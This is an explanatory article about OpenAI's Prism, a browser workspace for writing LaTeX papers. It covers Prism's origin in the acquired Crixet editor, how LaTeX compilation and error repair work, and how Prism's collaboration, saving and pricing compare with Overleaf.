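# OpenAI's Prism: its features at launch and the Crixet platform beneath it

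## What Prism is and how a LaTeX paper is made

Prism is a browser workspace for writing scientific papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system, with an AI model that works inside the document. OpenAI launched it on 27 January 2026, free for anyone with a personal ChatGPT account. According to the launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (2026), Prism developed from Crixet, a LaTeX platform that OpenAI had bought. OpenAI will close Prism on 1 January 2027, as the Japanese software news site 窓の杜 reported in *OpenAI、科学論文執筆環境「Prism」を2027年1月1日で終了* (2026).

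### From source to PDF

A word processor shows the finished page while the author types. In LaTeX (pronounced "LAH-tek" or "LAY-tek"), the author instead writes a plain text file, called the source, and marks what each piece of text is, such as a title, a heading or an equation. A program called the TeX engine then turns the source into a PDF. Running this program is called compiling the paper, and authors do it repeatedly as they write to see how the pages look. The LaTeX Project's *An introduction to LaTeX* explains the design as a division of labour, in which designers decide how an article looks and authors "get on with writing documents". Its sample source declares an article, a title, an author and a date, then gives the text, "Hello world!", without setting a font or type size.

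The source, usually a file whose name ends in .tex, has a preamble followed by a body. The preamble holds the settings. It states the document class (such as article, book or report) and loads packages, which are add-ons that supply more commands. Overleaf, the best-known browser service for LaTeX, says in its tutorial *Learn LaTeX in 30 minutes* that there are thousands of free packages. The package graphicx imports pictures, amsmath adds mathematical features, and TikZ draws diagrams from written commands. The body contains the text of the paper.

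These ten lines make a complete, if tiny, paper:

```latex
\documentclass{article}
\begin{document}
A body at rest has energy in proportion to its mass \cite{einstein}:
\begin{equation} \label{eq:rest}
E = mc^2
\end{equation}
Equation \ref{eq:rest} sets the scale of nuclear reactions.
\bibliographystyle{plain}
\bibliography{refs}
\end{document}
```

| Command in the source | Result in the PDF |
|---|---|
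| `\documentclass{article}` | The standard article layout |
| `\begin{document}`, `\end{document}` | Nothing visible; they enclose the text to typeset |
| `\cite{einstein}` | A number in square brackets, matching an entry in the reference list |
| `\begin{equation}`, `\end{equation}` | The formula on a line of its own, with an equation number |
| `^2` | A raised 2 |
| `\label{eq:rest}` | Nothing visible; it ties the name `eq:rest` to the equation's number |
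| `\ref{eq:rest}` | That number, here 1 |
| `\bibliographystyle{plain}` | The format of the reference list |
| `\bibliography{refs}` | The reference list itself, built from the file refs.bib |

The author never types the number of an equation. If the author adds an equation above this one, LaTeX renumbers this one as 2 at the next compilation and updates the sentence that refers to it. This takes two passes. On the first, the engine writes each label and its number to an auxiliary file, and on the second it reads that file and fills in the references. Authors who run LaTeX on their own computers therefore have to compile twice, as Overleaf's *Cross referencing sections and equations* explains, or use latexmk, a program that repeats the runs for them. On Overleaf, the references work immediately.

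Citations need one more file, the bibliography file (here refs.bib), which holds a record of each work's authors, title, journal and year under a short key such as `einstein`. According to Overleaf's *Creating a bibliography*, LaTeX checks every citation command during compilation, inserts a citation in the right style and generates the reference list. Because the records contain no formatting, an author who moves the paper to another journal can change the style without editing the records. If a key has no matching record, a question mark appears in the PDF in place of the citation.

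### Why researchers use LaTeX, and why they struggle with it

Authors usually choose LaTeX for mathematics. It can typeset very complex formulas and tables, and it automatically handles the numbering, cross-references and bibliography that authors would otherwise maintain by hand. Because the source keeps content separate from style, a publisher can also provide a journal template for authors to write in.

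Researchers also use LaTeX because it is customary. The LaTeX Project calls it the de facto standard for scientific documents. On arXiv, the server where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers before publication, 90% of submissions are in TeX format, most of them LaTeX, according to the server's page *Accessible HTML*. Under its *Submission Guidelines*, arXiv does not accept a PDF made from LaTeX source, so these authors have to submit the source, and a writing tool that gave them only finished pages would be of little use.

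Many researchers write in Microsoft Word, so Engadget's launch-day report, *OpenAI releases Prism, a Claude Code-like app for scientific research*, went too far in saying that nearly the entire scientific community relies on LaTeX. Knauff and Nejasmic (2014) compared the two groups in *An Efficiency Comparison of Document Preparation Systems Used in Academic Research*. Forty researchers from different disciplines used one program or the other to prepare texts ranging from plain prose to passages with several equations. The LaTeX users wrote less in the same time and made more errors. On most measures LaTeX experts did worse than Word novices, yet LaTeX users more often said they enjoyed their software. The test covered only the preparation of set texts, not months of revision with co-authors, when automatic numbering and restyling save the most work. It is therefore better evidence of how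 efficiently people type LaTeX than of how efficiently they write a whole paper in it.

Part of that difficulty is the delay between writing and seeing the result. Word shows bold text on the screen at once, while a LaTeX author writes a command and sees the bold text only after compiling. *Thou Shalt Be Reproducible! A Technology Perspective* describes this as typically the hardest thing for beginners.

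The delay also makes mistakes harder to find. One missing brace can stop a compilation, and the error message may point to a line some way from the fault. *tmu* (2026), a paper that proposes a different representation for scientific documents, blames the language itself. All commands and variables share a single global table, so one package can interfere with another, and authors often end up switching off pieces of the source step by step until the fault shows itself. The paper has an alternative to promote, but OpenAI gives much the same advice. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting and Getting Help in Prism*, a help page as it stood in May 2026, recommends that users whose paper never finishes compiling comment out sections, and then smaller parts of those sections, until it does. (To comment out a line is to put a percent sign in front of it, so that the engine skips it.)

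*Bibby AI* (2026), which presents a competing editor, gives some idea of what goes wrong. It sorts 500 LaTeX errors by kind:

| Kind of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Unknown commands | 112 |
| Mathematics, such as a missing dollar sign | 98 |
| Tables and figures | 86 |
| Undefined references and citations | 79 |
| Missing or incompatible packages | 74 |
| Character encoding and fonts | 51 |

The collection mixes bug reports from a help forum, errors from graduate students' manuscripts and errors that the developers planted in conference papers. The counts therefore show the range of errors but are weak evidence of how often each kind occurs in daily work. Overleaf's *Bibliography management with bibtex*, which draws on the company's support work, places bibliographies among the topics that many newcomers find complicated.

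### What Overleaf had already solved

Overleaf began with two mathematicians, John Hammersley and John Lees-Miller, who were working on a driverless taxi system and found no easy way to write papers about it with their colleagues. Hammersley told the story in Cambridge University Press' *Making academic collaboration easier*, when Overleaf had half a million users. The two created the service in 2011, and it merged with ShareLaTeX in 2017, according to Overleaf's *About us*. By August 2026, Overleaf's *Why LaTeX?* claimed more than 25 million users.

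Overleaf keeps both the source and the TeX engine on its servers. An author opens a project in the browser, edits the text, and presses Recompile to get the new PDF in the same workspace, or sets the service to recompile after every edit. Nobody has to install LaTeX, and co-authors no longer have to work out why a paper compiles on one laptop and fails on another. They share one project, with comments, tracked changes and a document history, instead of mailing files back and forth. People who would rather not look at code can use the Visual Editor, which has buttons for tables and figures and writes the LaTeX for them.

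Overleaf charges for some of its features. *Goodbye to Overleaf?* (Seah, 2026), written for the Singapore Management University library in March 2026, compared its plans and described it as the predominant platform for writing LaTeX with other researchers. The free plan allowed one collaborator per project and kept no document history. The premium plan allowed ten, kept the history and connected to reference managers such as Zotero and Mendeley, which collect and store citations. Overleaf's AI assistant required a separate subscription on top of that.

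### OpenAI's case for Prism

In its launch post, OpenAI argued that the everyday work of research "remains fragmented across disconnected tools". It said researchers lose context and concentration as they move between editors, PDFs, LaTeX compilers, reference managers and separate chat windows, but it didn't measure the loss. The description also fits an author with LaTeX on a laptop better than an Overleaf user. Overleaf users already had the editor, compiler and PDF in one place and could pay to connect a reference manager, so those without the AI subscription were missing only the chatbot.

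Press coverage singled out the built-in AI. heise online's *Prism* described the benefit as no longer needing to keep ChatGPT and a writing tool open side by side. TechInformed's *OpenAI launches Prism, a free workspace that embeds GPT-5.2 into scientific writing* called the launch "a workflow play, not autonomous science". That fairly describes most of Prism, although OpenAI also invited researchers to test hypotheses in the chat.

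Suppose the author adds a photograph to the ten-line paper with the command `\includegraphics{reactor}` but forgets to load the graphicx package, which defines that command. Compiling the paper then produces the error "undefined control sequence", which means that LaTeX has no definition for the command. In the old routine, the author copies the message and a few lines around it into a chatbot in another tab and asks what is wrong. Those lines don't show that the preamble lacks `\usepackage{graphicx}`, so the author must either paste the preamble as well or rely on the chatbot to guess. The author then copies the missing line into the paper above `\begin{document}` and compiles again. If the chatbot has returned a whole rewritten passage, the author must also check that no label or citation key has changed.

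According to OpenAI's help page, a red marker in Prism's margin flags the error, and the author can ask the assistant to fix it in a panel at the bottom of the workspace. The assistant has access to the project, so the author doesn't need to paste anything. It explains the error and proposes an in-place edit to the source, which the author can keep or undo before recompiling to see whether it worked. HKUST Library's guide *Prism* demonstrates this on a project whose figures were missing from the PDF, and reports that the "Fix with AI" button solved the problem within seconds.

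Prism removes the copying, but users still have to check its work. When Seah asked Prism to rebuild a plot from a screenshot, the assistant added a missing plotting package to the preamble, much as in the example above. The paper still failed to compile until Seah changed a colour setting by hand.

OpenAI named these functions at launch:

- chat with GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning model that served as Prism's assistant
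- drafting and revision with the full document as context
- literature search, with relevant papers worked into the manuscript
- creation and reworking of equations, citations and figures
- conversion of whiteboard equations and diagrams into LaTeX
- real-time collaboration with co-authors, students and advisors
- in-place edits on request
- optional voice editing for simple changes

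## Crixet, the LaTeX platform OpenAI bought

Crixet was a browser-based LaTeX editor from a start-up of the same name. Its founder, Victor Powell, left Meta around the start of 2023 to look for a project of his own. In Latent Space's *Prism* (2026), a podcast interview released on launch day, Powell said that people understood the idea for Crixet as soon as he presented it, and that he then spent about a year and a half building it. Preqin's *Crixet*, a profile from a private-investment data company, gives the founding year as 2024, which fits Powell's account, and the location as Austin, Texas.

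### What Crixet offered

By March 2025 Crixet was in a beta test that admitted people gradually. Mueller (2025) described using it in *Anyone experienced crixet.com?*, a thread on the LaTeX Users Group mailing list. Mueller was looking for an alternative to Overleaf after an outage caused serious trouble, and was admitted to the beta overnight. Mueller was used to the code editor VS Code and the keyboard commands of Vim, an older editor, and could work the same way in Crixet. Comments and collaboration seemed much smoother than on Overleaf, and users could turn the AI off completely. These were first impressions, though, and Mueller had not yet persuaded any co-authors to try Crixet.

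Crixet gained a practical advantage later that year, when Overleaf cut the compile-time limit on its free plan to about ten seconds. In *Are there any AlTEXnatives?*, Beaucoral (2025), a doctoral candidate in economics, considered that too short for a thesis or a paper full of TikZ drawings and reviewed the alternatives. Beaucoral called Crixet a promising newcomer and recommended it for quick drafts with co-authors. It had real-time editing, a version history and synchronisation with Git, a program for tracking and merging changes to files. Early users also reported that the free service allowed longer compile times, though Beaucoral did not test this. On the technology forum Hacker News, the user vitalnodo recalled that Crixet could compile more complex documents than Overleaf and that people could share projects without registering.

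Preqin's profile also lists code completion, Zotero integration, and support for phones and tablets. It describes a business that sold subscriptions, but this is doubtful because the profile conflates Crixet with Prism, and Mueller used Crixet for free and could only guess which features might cost money later.

Crixet had its own AI agent, called Chirp. The name is presumably a pun on "cricket", which is how automatic transcripts of the podcast spell the company's name. Engadget reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking took Chirp's place in Prism, but did not say what Chirp could do or which model it ran on. Crixet was therefore already an AI editor when OpenAI found it. This put off Peter Flynn, who has written a guide to LaTeX. He replied "I'll pass, thanks" in the mailing-list thread after seeing the words "use AI" on Crixet's site.

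### From the browser to the server

Crixet at first compiled papers in the user's browser with WebAssembly, so it needed no installed copy of LaTeX and, unlike Overleaf, no TeX engine on a server.

Desktop software normally consists of instructions for one type of processor. WebAssembly, or WASM, is a set of instructions that every major browser can convert for whatever processor it is running on. A developer can translate an existing program, such as a TeX engine, into WebAssembly and put it on a web page, where visitors can run it without installing it.

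Crixet never opened its code, but other projects show how the method works. SwiftLaTeX supplies TeX engines for use in web pages, and TeXlyre's *Interactive Demo* lets visitors try in-browser LaTeX for themselves. For a paper like the ten-line example above, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The browser loads the page and downloads the TeX engine in WebAssembly form.
2. The page puts the .tex and .bib files into a simulated file system in the browser's memory, where the engine expects to find them.
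3. The engine reads the source. If the paper needs a package that the browser doesn't have, the page fetches it from a server.
4. A second WebAssembly program builds the reference list from the .bib file, and the engine runs again to fill in the numbers.
5. The page displays the finished PDF.

The user's computer does all the typesetting, so the company doesn't pay for the computing time and has little reason to limit how long a compilation takes. This is a considerable advantage for a start-up with a free product.

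Crixet nevertheless moved compilation to servers. Powell gave the reasons in the Hacker News thread about Prism's launch, where he posts as vicapow. (He used the same name on X in March 2026 to announce that Prism was getting Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as Neowin reported.) The further the work went, he wrote, the clearer it became that full LaTeX support in WebAssembly "would mean simulating an entire linux distribution", that is, a whole operating system with its usual collection of programs. He wanted to support three things in particular:

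- Beamer, which makes presentation slides
- LuaLaTeX, a version of LaTeX with a built-in programming language, Lua
- phones, which did not have the resources to run the WebAssembly version

The comparison with Linux describes a real difficulty, because LaTeX often relies on other programs. Many authors prepare their references with Biber, a separate program written in Perl. The minted package, which colours code samples, calls a Python program. On a Linux server, LaTeX can start these programs directly. A WebAssembly program has no operating system around it, so the developer has to bring each helper and the language it needs into the browser, then find a way for LaTeX to call it.

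The experience of TeXlyre, another browser editor, suggests that Powell was right about the toolchain as a whole, though not about every part of it. Abawi, who maintains TeXlyre, explains in *LaTeX WebAssembly Engine Modernization* that its first engine came from SwiftLaTeX and was stuck at the 2020 edition of TeX Live, the standard collection of LaTeX programs and packages. Packages released after 2020 failed to compile, LuaLaTeX was unavailable, and the full collection was too big to put in a browser. In 2026, with the help of a grant, Abawi moved TeXlyre to that year's edition and got LuaLaTeX working. But its demo still can't run Biber or minted, or include SVG images (a common format for diagrams), because all of these need outside programs.

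Beamer is harder to explain, because it consists of ordinary LaTeX files and needs no operating system of its own. Beamer slides load many packages and can be slow to compile, which may have been the problem, but Powell didn't elaborate.

Another Hacker News user asked about support for Typst, a newer typesetting system that compiles almost instantly. Powell said Typst would be much easier to integrate than LaTeX, but he wasn't sure how popular it was in academia. He was working with LaTeX because researchers already used it.

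With compilation on a server, the browser only has to send the source and show the resulting PDF, which a phone can do. The server can also run any program that LaTeX calls for. But the author needs a connection for every compilation, and somebody has to pay for the servers. The commenter storystarling pointed out that LaTeX is surprisingly heavy to run and asked Powell how the margins could work at scale, but the thread contains no reply. Overleaf dealt with the same expense by setting a ten-second limit. As the commenter crazygringo observed, the cost was trivial for OpenAI beside that of its models. The purchase therefore removed a problem that an independent Crixet would have had to solve with fees or limits.

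The move also meant that authors had to upload unpublished papers to compile them. This changed little for shared projects, since collaborative editing services normally keep files on their servers anyway. Who owned the servers mattered more. heise online warned readers to assume that OpenAI could see everything in Prism. In the same Hacker News discussion, several people worried that OpenAI would train its models on their research, and Prism reminded others of PRISM, the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed. Powell replied that users had full control over whether OpenAI used their data to improve its models.

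### How OpenAI bought it

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, went looking for a company like Crixet. He told Latent Space that software engineers had become faster partly because of better models and partly because AI was built into the tools they already used, and that OpenAI wanted to do the same for scientists. Writing and publishing papers was an obvious place to start, and Weil thought the tools for it had hardly changed since he was in graduate school.

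Weil came across Crixet on Reddit, possibly in its LaTeX forum. Crixet's site didn't make clear who was behind it, and Weil took some time to find Powell on Twitter. Weil then sent Powell an unsolicited message with a phone number. They spoke by phone, then over Zoom, and eventually met in San Francisco to make the deal. Powell first heard the full story during the interview.

Crixet had a public website, and people were discussing it on a mailing list ten months before the sale became public, so the claim in the podcast's episode notes that Powell built it "in stealth" is misleading. Weil did have trouble finding the founder. Powell explained that the company had focused so completely on the product that it was almost embarrassing how little attention it gave to anything else.

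OpenAI announced the purchase on 27 January 2026, together with Prism, but had bought Crixet earlier. According to the launch post, OpenAI had acquired Crixet and "has since evolved" it into Prism, and TechInformed also puts the development of Prism after the purchase. By launch day Powell was already Prism's product lead and was showing the finished product to interviewers in OpenAI's office. Engadget wrote that OpenAI was "announcing it acquired today" the platform, which could suggest that the purchase took place on launch day.

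It is unclear how much earlier the sale took place. If Powell started in 2024 and worked on Crixet for about a year and a half before joining OpenAI, the sale took place between mid-2025 and January 2026. Beaucoral recommended Crixet in October 2025 and treated it as an independent service, but this doesn't narrow the range because OpenAI had not yet disclosed any deal. Preqin lists the deal date as 28 January 2026, the day after OpenAI described the purchase as done, so the date is probably when the news reached the database.

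Six months later, on 30 July 2026, the law firm Proskauer (2026) announced that it had advised Crixet on the sale. Partners Chris Ahn, for mergers, and Wai Choy, for technology, led a team that included tax lawyers. The announcement confirms from the seller's side that OpenAI bought the company and did not just hire its founder. It gives neither a price nor a closing date, and Preqin lists the terms as undisclosed.

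According to the episode notes, Weil also brought Crixet's team into OpenAI, and in the interview he told Powell it was awesome "to have you guys here". Neither source gives the number of people who joined, and Powell is the only team member named.

The programmer Simon Willison described the deal as one of several purchases OpenAI made in early 2026, including that of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications. Willison noted that Crixet was closed source. This later mattered to its users because nobody outside OpenAI can copy the code and continue developing it if the company loses interest, as people can with open-source software.

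### What Prism inherited

Crixet already had an AI agent, which OpenAI replaced, although in its launch post OpenAI credits Crixet with "a mature writing and collaboration environment" and itself with the AI. "Mature" was also generous for an editor that had been in beta ten months earlier and that Beaucoral had described in October as still growing.

| | Crixet before the purchase | Prism at launch |
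|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | Its own, Chirp; in March 2025 users could turn the AI off | GPT-5.2 Thinking, apparently with no way to turn it off |
| Compilation | In the browser, later on servers | On servers |
| Working with co-authors | Real-time editing and comments | Real-time editing and comments, for any number of people |
| Registration | Not required for sharing a project | A personal ChatGPT account |
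| Price | Free in beta | Free |

Real-time collaboration and comments, which OpenAI listed as Prism features, therefore came from Crixet, as did the browser-based LaTeX editor that requires no installation. Literature search, the conversion of whiteboard drawings and voice editing appear only in descriptions of Prism. OpenAI probably added them, although Chirp may have had some version of them.

Some users criticized the parts Prism inherited. On launch day the Hacker News user DominikPeters called it a very basic alternative to Overleaf, with few of its features and a shallow ChatGPT wrapper on top, and preferred to write on a local computer with a coding agent. Another user, radioactivist, could open a comment but could not close it or edit it after typing it. Mueller had singled out comments for praise the year before, so either something had broken during the conversion or Mueller had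 not tested them thoroughly.

Powell attributed the first complaint to Prism's plain interface, which he thought hid how much the AI could do. He agreed that a local set-up worked for people who knew the tools, but argued that most researchers shouldn't have to learn Git, a code editor and a LaTeX installation just to write a paper with someone else. The same argument applied to Crixet, and to Overleaf before it. Mueller's first question about Crixet was whether it could replace Overleaf.

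### Users who had not wanted the AI

After Prism launched, OpenAI did not offer Crixet separately, according to Engadget. Anyone who wanted to keep using the editor had to use Prism.

Some people liked Crixet for reasons other than its AI. The Hacker News user regenschutz, who had written in Crixet without using its AI features before switching to Typst, remembered it as a much better alternative to Overleaf. "Sad to see that AI will be forced on all Crixet users now", regenschutz wrote. vitalnodo also noted that there would apparently be no way to disable the AI, and hoped that OpenAI would not put artificial limits on the core features.

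"Forced" is a strong word, since according to the launch post the assistant changes a document when a user asks it to, so an author could ignore it and type LaTeX as before. But users did lose an option. Mueller had been able to remove the AI altogether, and ignoring the chat panel was no substitute for an author who didn't want an AI company handling an unpublished manuscript. It is hard to tell how many users felt this way, because the complaint comes from a handful of forum posts, and regenschutz had already left Crixet for another system.

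Other commenters were more concerned about whether Prism would last. crazygringo, who ran a private copy of Overleaf to avoid its subscription, found a free competitor tempting but doubted that it would still exist in a couple of years. OpenAI has since set a closing date for Prism less than a year after that comment. Overleaf publishes a community edition that universities and research groups can run on their own servers, with no limit on compile time, so its users can switch to that if the company changes its terms. Crixet's users can't keep its editor, though they can move their LaTeX files elsewhere.

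## Writing, compiling and sharing a paper in the browser

Prism stores each paper as a project, a folder that holds the .tex files, the bibliography file and the images. To start from scratch, an author signs in, clicks "+ New" and gets a simple template to write over. The source is on the left of the screen and the PDF on the right, with the chat box at the bottom. In a February 2026 review, a month after launch, HKUST Library warned that people in Hong Kong could reach Prism only through a VPN.

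### Importing a paper

HKUST Library expected most people to arrive with a paper already under way. For a paper on Overleaf, OpenAI gave these steps in its help page of May 2026:

1. In Overleaf's project list, the author clicks the download icon beside the project, and Overleaf saves the whole project to the author's computer as a .zip file. Ticking several projects first downloads them together.
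2. In Prism, the author opens the Import menu and chooses the .zip file, or drags the file into the All Projects view.
3. Prism unpacks the file, creates a project and opens it for editing.

An author whose paper is on a laptop can upload the folder as it is. If an upload hangs, OpenAI recommends trying again and, if that fails, sending the .zip file to its support staff.

HKUST Library found that imported papers commonly show alerts under "Tools", in the top-right corner, or have figures missing from the PDF. File paths may be one cause of the missing figures. Suppose the main file and the picture `reactor` are at the top of the project, and the main file pulls in a chapter from a subfolder. The chapter loads the picture with `\includegraphics{reactor}`. LaTeX normally finds the picture because it searches from the main file's folder. But OpenAI tells Prism users to write the path relative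 to the .tex file that loads the picture, which here means `\includegraphics{../reactor}`, where `../` stands for the folder above. If Prism does work this way, a paper that compiled on Overleaf can lose its figures on import, and the corrected line can fail when the author moves the paper back.

### Editing, compiling and exporting

The author then edits the source, compiles it and checks the PDF, much as on Overleaf. Refreshing the page in Prism forces a clean build, in which the TeX engine starts again without the auxiliary files from earlier runs. This can clear errors caused by a damaged auxiliary file rather than by the source. An interrupted compilation can leave such files behind, according to Overleaf's *Stop on first error*, and Overleaf has a "Recompile from scratch" command to clear them.

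Prism compiles papers on OpenAI's servers, and this server-side compilation dates from Crixet. In July 2026, OpenAI's product page advertised unlimited compile time. Overleaf stops a compilation after 10 seconds on its free plan and 240 seconds on its paid plans, according to its *Plan limits*.

A time limit does help authors notice mistakes that make LaTeX run forever, such as a command that calls itself. Overleaf stops such a run at the time limit, so the author can see that something is wrong. In Prism, the author may see only a compilation that never finishes, and can't easily tell whether the paper is broken or just slow.

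OpenAI also warned that rare, outdated or unmaintained packages could cause unexpected errors. When LaTeX can't find a package, it reports that a file such as `amsmathz.sty` is missing. LearnLaTeX's *Dealing with errors* points out that a spelling mistake produces the same message. In this example, the author has typed an extra "z" after `amsmath`. If the name is right, the author can usually upload the package's .sty file to the project, because LaTeX looks there too. Beamer, the slide package that Powell had wanted to support, evidently works in Prism, since OpenAI's help page includes advice on showing program code in Beamer slides.

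To export a paper, the author clicks the project's name and chooses Export. Prism downloads the project as a .zip file, sometimes after taking a few seconds to connect to the server. Because the source is ordinary LaTeX, the author can open it in Overleaf or on a laptop, or submit it to a journal.

### Finding and repairing errors

When a compilation fails, Prism shows the compile log (the TeX engine's record of the run) in the pane where the PDF would be. It also marks errors in red and warnings in yellow in the margin of the source. Many warnings are harmless. For example, "Overfull \hbox" means that a line of text is too wide for its column, and the author can ignore it if the page looks right.

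The line number in an error message shows where TeX detected the problem, which may be far from the mistake. Here is the ten-line paper again with a title, an author, a date and one more sentence. The line numbers on the left are not part of the source.

```text
 1  \documentclass{article}
 2  \title{Energy at rest
 3  \author{A. Researcher}
 4  \date{May 2026}
 5  \begin{document}
 6  \maketitle
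 7  A body at rest has energy in proportion to its mass \cite{einstein}:
 8  \begin{equation} \label{eq:rest}
 9  E = mc^2
10  \end{equation}
11  Equation \ref{eq:rest} sets the scale of nuclear reactions.
12
13  A heavier body therefore has more energy at rest.
14  \bibliographystyle{plain}
15  \bibliography{refs}
16  \end{document}
```

The author has left out the closing brace after "Energy at rest" in line 2. TeX therefore treats everything that follows as part of the title, including the author's name, the command that begins the document and the equation. A title can't contain a paragraph break, so TeX stops at the first blank line, which is line 12. The log, slightly shortened, looks like this:

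```text
Runaway argument?
{Energy at rest \author {A. Researcher} \date {May 2026} ...
! Paragraph ended before \title was complete.
l.12

! LaTeX Error: Missing \begin{document}.
l.13 A
```

The first message gives line 12, ten lines below the mistake, but it also includes `\title` and the text from the open brace onwards, so the author can find line 2. INED's *LaTeX/Errors and Warnings* has a similar case with a brace missing after the date.

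The second message is misleading, because `\begin{document}` is in line 5. After the first error, TeX discarded the unfinished title, including `\begin{document}`, and continued from line 12. It therefore reached the sentence in line 13 without having begun the document. An author who believed the message might add a second `\begin{document}` above line 13, which would remove the message but leave the title and the equation missing from the PDF. Adding one brace to line 2 removes both errors.

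For this reason OpenAI tells users to concentrate on the first error in the log, and LearnLaTeX's *More on* gives the same advice with a smaller example. An author types an underscore in ordinary text, where LaTeX doesn't allow one. TeX treats the underscore as part of a formula and inserts a dollar sign, the mark that opens a formula. It then reads the opening dollar sign of a real formula later in the line as the end of the first one, and reports an error in a formula that was correct. Overleaf has a setting that stops compilation at the first error, so later ones don't appear. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention such a setting in Prism.

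A missing brace is harder to find in a section heading than in a title, because TeX doesn't stop at a paragraph break when it looks for the heading's closing brace. It can read on to the end of the file, and then it has no useful line number to report. In *Error ! File ended while scanning use of \@xdblarg*, DavideIng (2018) asked the LaTeX.org forum about the resulting message. Almost three years later, another user thanked the forum's administrator, Stefan Kottwitz, for the answer, which had ended an hour's search for one missing brace. In a similar thread, *File ended while scanning use of \@ssect*, mheyna asked why LaTeX hadn't indicated the line. Kottwitz suspected that the editor was hiding part of the message and recommended checking the full log. Sometimes a missing brace causes only a warning in the log. For example, if an author mistakenly closes a passage of large type with a parenthesis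 instead of a brace, the rest of the paper comes out large.

An author who doesn't want to read logs can ask Prism's assistant about a marker, paste in the first error message, or click "Fix with AI". For the paper above, the assistant should propose adding a brace at the end of line 2, with Keep and Undo buttons. If the author says only that the document won't compile, the assistant asks questions to narrow down the cause.

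Overleaf has a very similar tool, which also runs on OpenAI's technology. According to Overleaf's *Error Assist*, the author clicks an error marker and then "Suggest fix", which shows the old lines in red and the new ones in green. When the author applies the change, Overleaf recompiles the paper automatically. Overleaf sends OpenAI the error message, the relevant lines and a list of the project's file names. Prism's assistant can draw on the whole project, which helps when the mistake is far from the line in the message, as it is here. The message about the title quotes enough of the source that either tool has a good chance of fixing the error.

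Neither library review counted how often Prism's repairs worked. HKUST Library showed successful examples. Seah, at the Singapore Management University library, several times got diagram code that did not compile and needed correction by hand. Creating a new diagram is a harder test than repairing a missing brace in existing text, but these failures show that the assistant could introduce errors as well as remove them.

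### Working with co-authors

Several people can edit a Prism project at once, and each sees the others' changes immediately. They can attach comments to passages and reply to one another. At launch OpenAI promised unlimited collaborators, with no charge for extra people.

A project's owner decides who can edit it and who can only view it. Editors need an invitation and an account. Anyone with the project's link can view the paper, but as of May 2026 no link allowed editing, which OpenAI described as deliberate. This prevents strangers who find the link from changing a draft, but the owner has to invite each co-author individually. If an invitation email did not arrive, the co-author could log in with the invited address and find the project there.

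Prism promised unlimited collaborators but admitted only personal ChatGPT accounts, and it excluded anyone who had ever belonged to a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise workspace. A university group could therefore add any number of students but might be unable to add a partner from a company that used ChatGPT.

Overleaf gives the owner more choice. A link can allow its holder to view, review or edit, according to Overleaf's *Sharing a project*. Reviewers can comment and suggest changes but can't alter the text directly, according to *Reviewing and reviewers*. This suits a supervisor who wants the student to decide on each correction. Editors and reviewers count towards the plan's limit on collaborators, and people who join through an editing link now count too, according to *Changes to project sharing*. *Premium features* lists unlimited viewers on every plan.

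Prism's feature list in July 2026 included comments but not tracked changes, which show who added or removed text and let a co-author accept or reject each change. Many research groups depend on them. In the launch-day Hacker News discussion, the user radioactivist said colleagues used Overleaf for its easy sharing and for group editing with tracked changes and comments. Before Overleaf, they had emailed one another files with names like "draft-new-FINAL-v4.tex". Prism's Keep and Undo buttons let an author review the assistant's edits, but OpenAI described nothing similar for edits by another person.

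### Saving and lost files

Early on, Prism sometimes failed to save people's work. Users reopened projects and found that files had reverted to an older version or disappeared. OpenAI said that Prism had relied on an outside provider to save projects, and that the provider couldn't keep up with a surge in use. OpenAI moved saving to its own system and added further safeguards. It didn't name the provider or give dates, but the surge probably followed the launch, and the fix was in place by May.

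A project could vanish from the list during a provider's outage without being lost. OpenAI told users to refresh the page, after which the project should reappear. If it didn't, support staff could help recover it.

By May, Prism had a version history that let users restore earlier versions of a project, and OpenAI was making backups about every ten minutes in case of another failure. Seah's comparison of 12 March lists no document history in Prism, so OpenAI either added it that spring or had made it hard to find. Crixet already had a version history in October 2025, according to Beaucoral.

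When a document freezes and text disappears, OpenAI advises the author to download the project as a .zip file before looking for an earlier version. The download preserves whatever remains if the restoration goes wrong.

Comments are less safe than the text. When text disappeared, a comment's anchor, the place in the text it refers to, could move, and OpenAI warned that it might not be able to recover the original position. Exported projects also left out comments. Prism is now closing, and 窓の杜 reported that OpenAI will delete the data on its servers after 1 January 2027. Unless OpenAI has changed the export since May, authors who want to keep their comments will need to copy them separately before then.

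### Prism and Overleaf compared

Overleaf improved its plans after the two library reviews. By September, according to Overleaf's *plans and pricing*, the free plan kept the last 24 hours of history, and the paid plans included an AI assistant without a second subscription. Overleaf marks its Standard plan as the most popular.

| Function | Overleaf free (September 2026) | Overleaf Standard (September 2026) | Prism (March to July 2026) |
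|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators besides the owner | 1 | 10 | Unlimited |
| Editing through a link | Yes, within the limit above | Yes, within the limit above | No |
| Tracked changes | No | Yes | Not in OpenAI's feature list |
| Compile-time limit | 10 seconds | 240 seconds | None |
| Document history | Previous 24 hours | Full | Yes, by May |
| Git and GitHub | No | Yes | No |
| Dropbox | No | Yes | No |
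| Visual Editor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Symbol palette | No | Yes | No |
| Templates | Library of templates | Library of templates | One simple template; the assistant can write others |
| AI help | 5 uses a day | 10 uses a day, plus an assistant | No daily limit, according to HKUST Library |

The lack of Git integration matters most to authors who like to work on their own computers. With Git, each co-author keeps a full copy of the paper, edits it in any program and merges the changes with everyone else's. In Prism, they had to export the project as a .zip file, edit it, import it as a new project and manually add any changes others had made in the meantime. In May, OpenAI called Git integration a high priority but gave no date. Beaucoral had listed Git synchronisation among Crixet's features, so OpenAI may have removed it when it turned Crixet into Prism.

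HKUST has no Overleaf subscription, although students and staff often ask for one, so its engineering librarian compared Prism with Overleaf's free plan and found Prism "a major upgrade". Singapore Management University pays for Overleaf's premium features, and in Prism Seah missed the Visual Editor and the symbol palette, which inserts mathematical symbols at a click.

Seah also had trouble deciding who Prism was for. Beginners had the most to gain from generated code but were the least able to fix it when it failed, while experienced authors could fix it but might find it long-winded and irritating. This is a fair objection to the assistant, but an author could ignore the AI entirely and still have unlimited co-authors and compile time for free.

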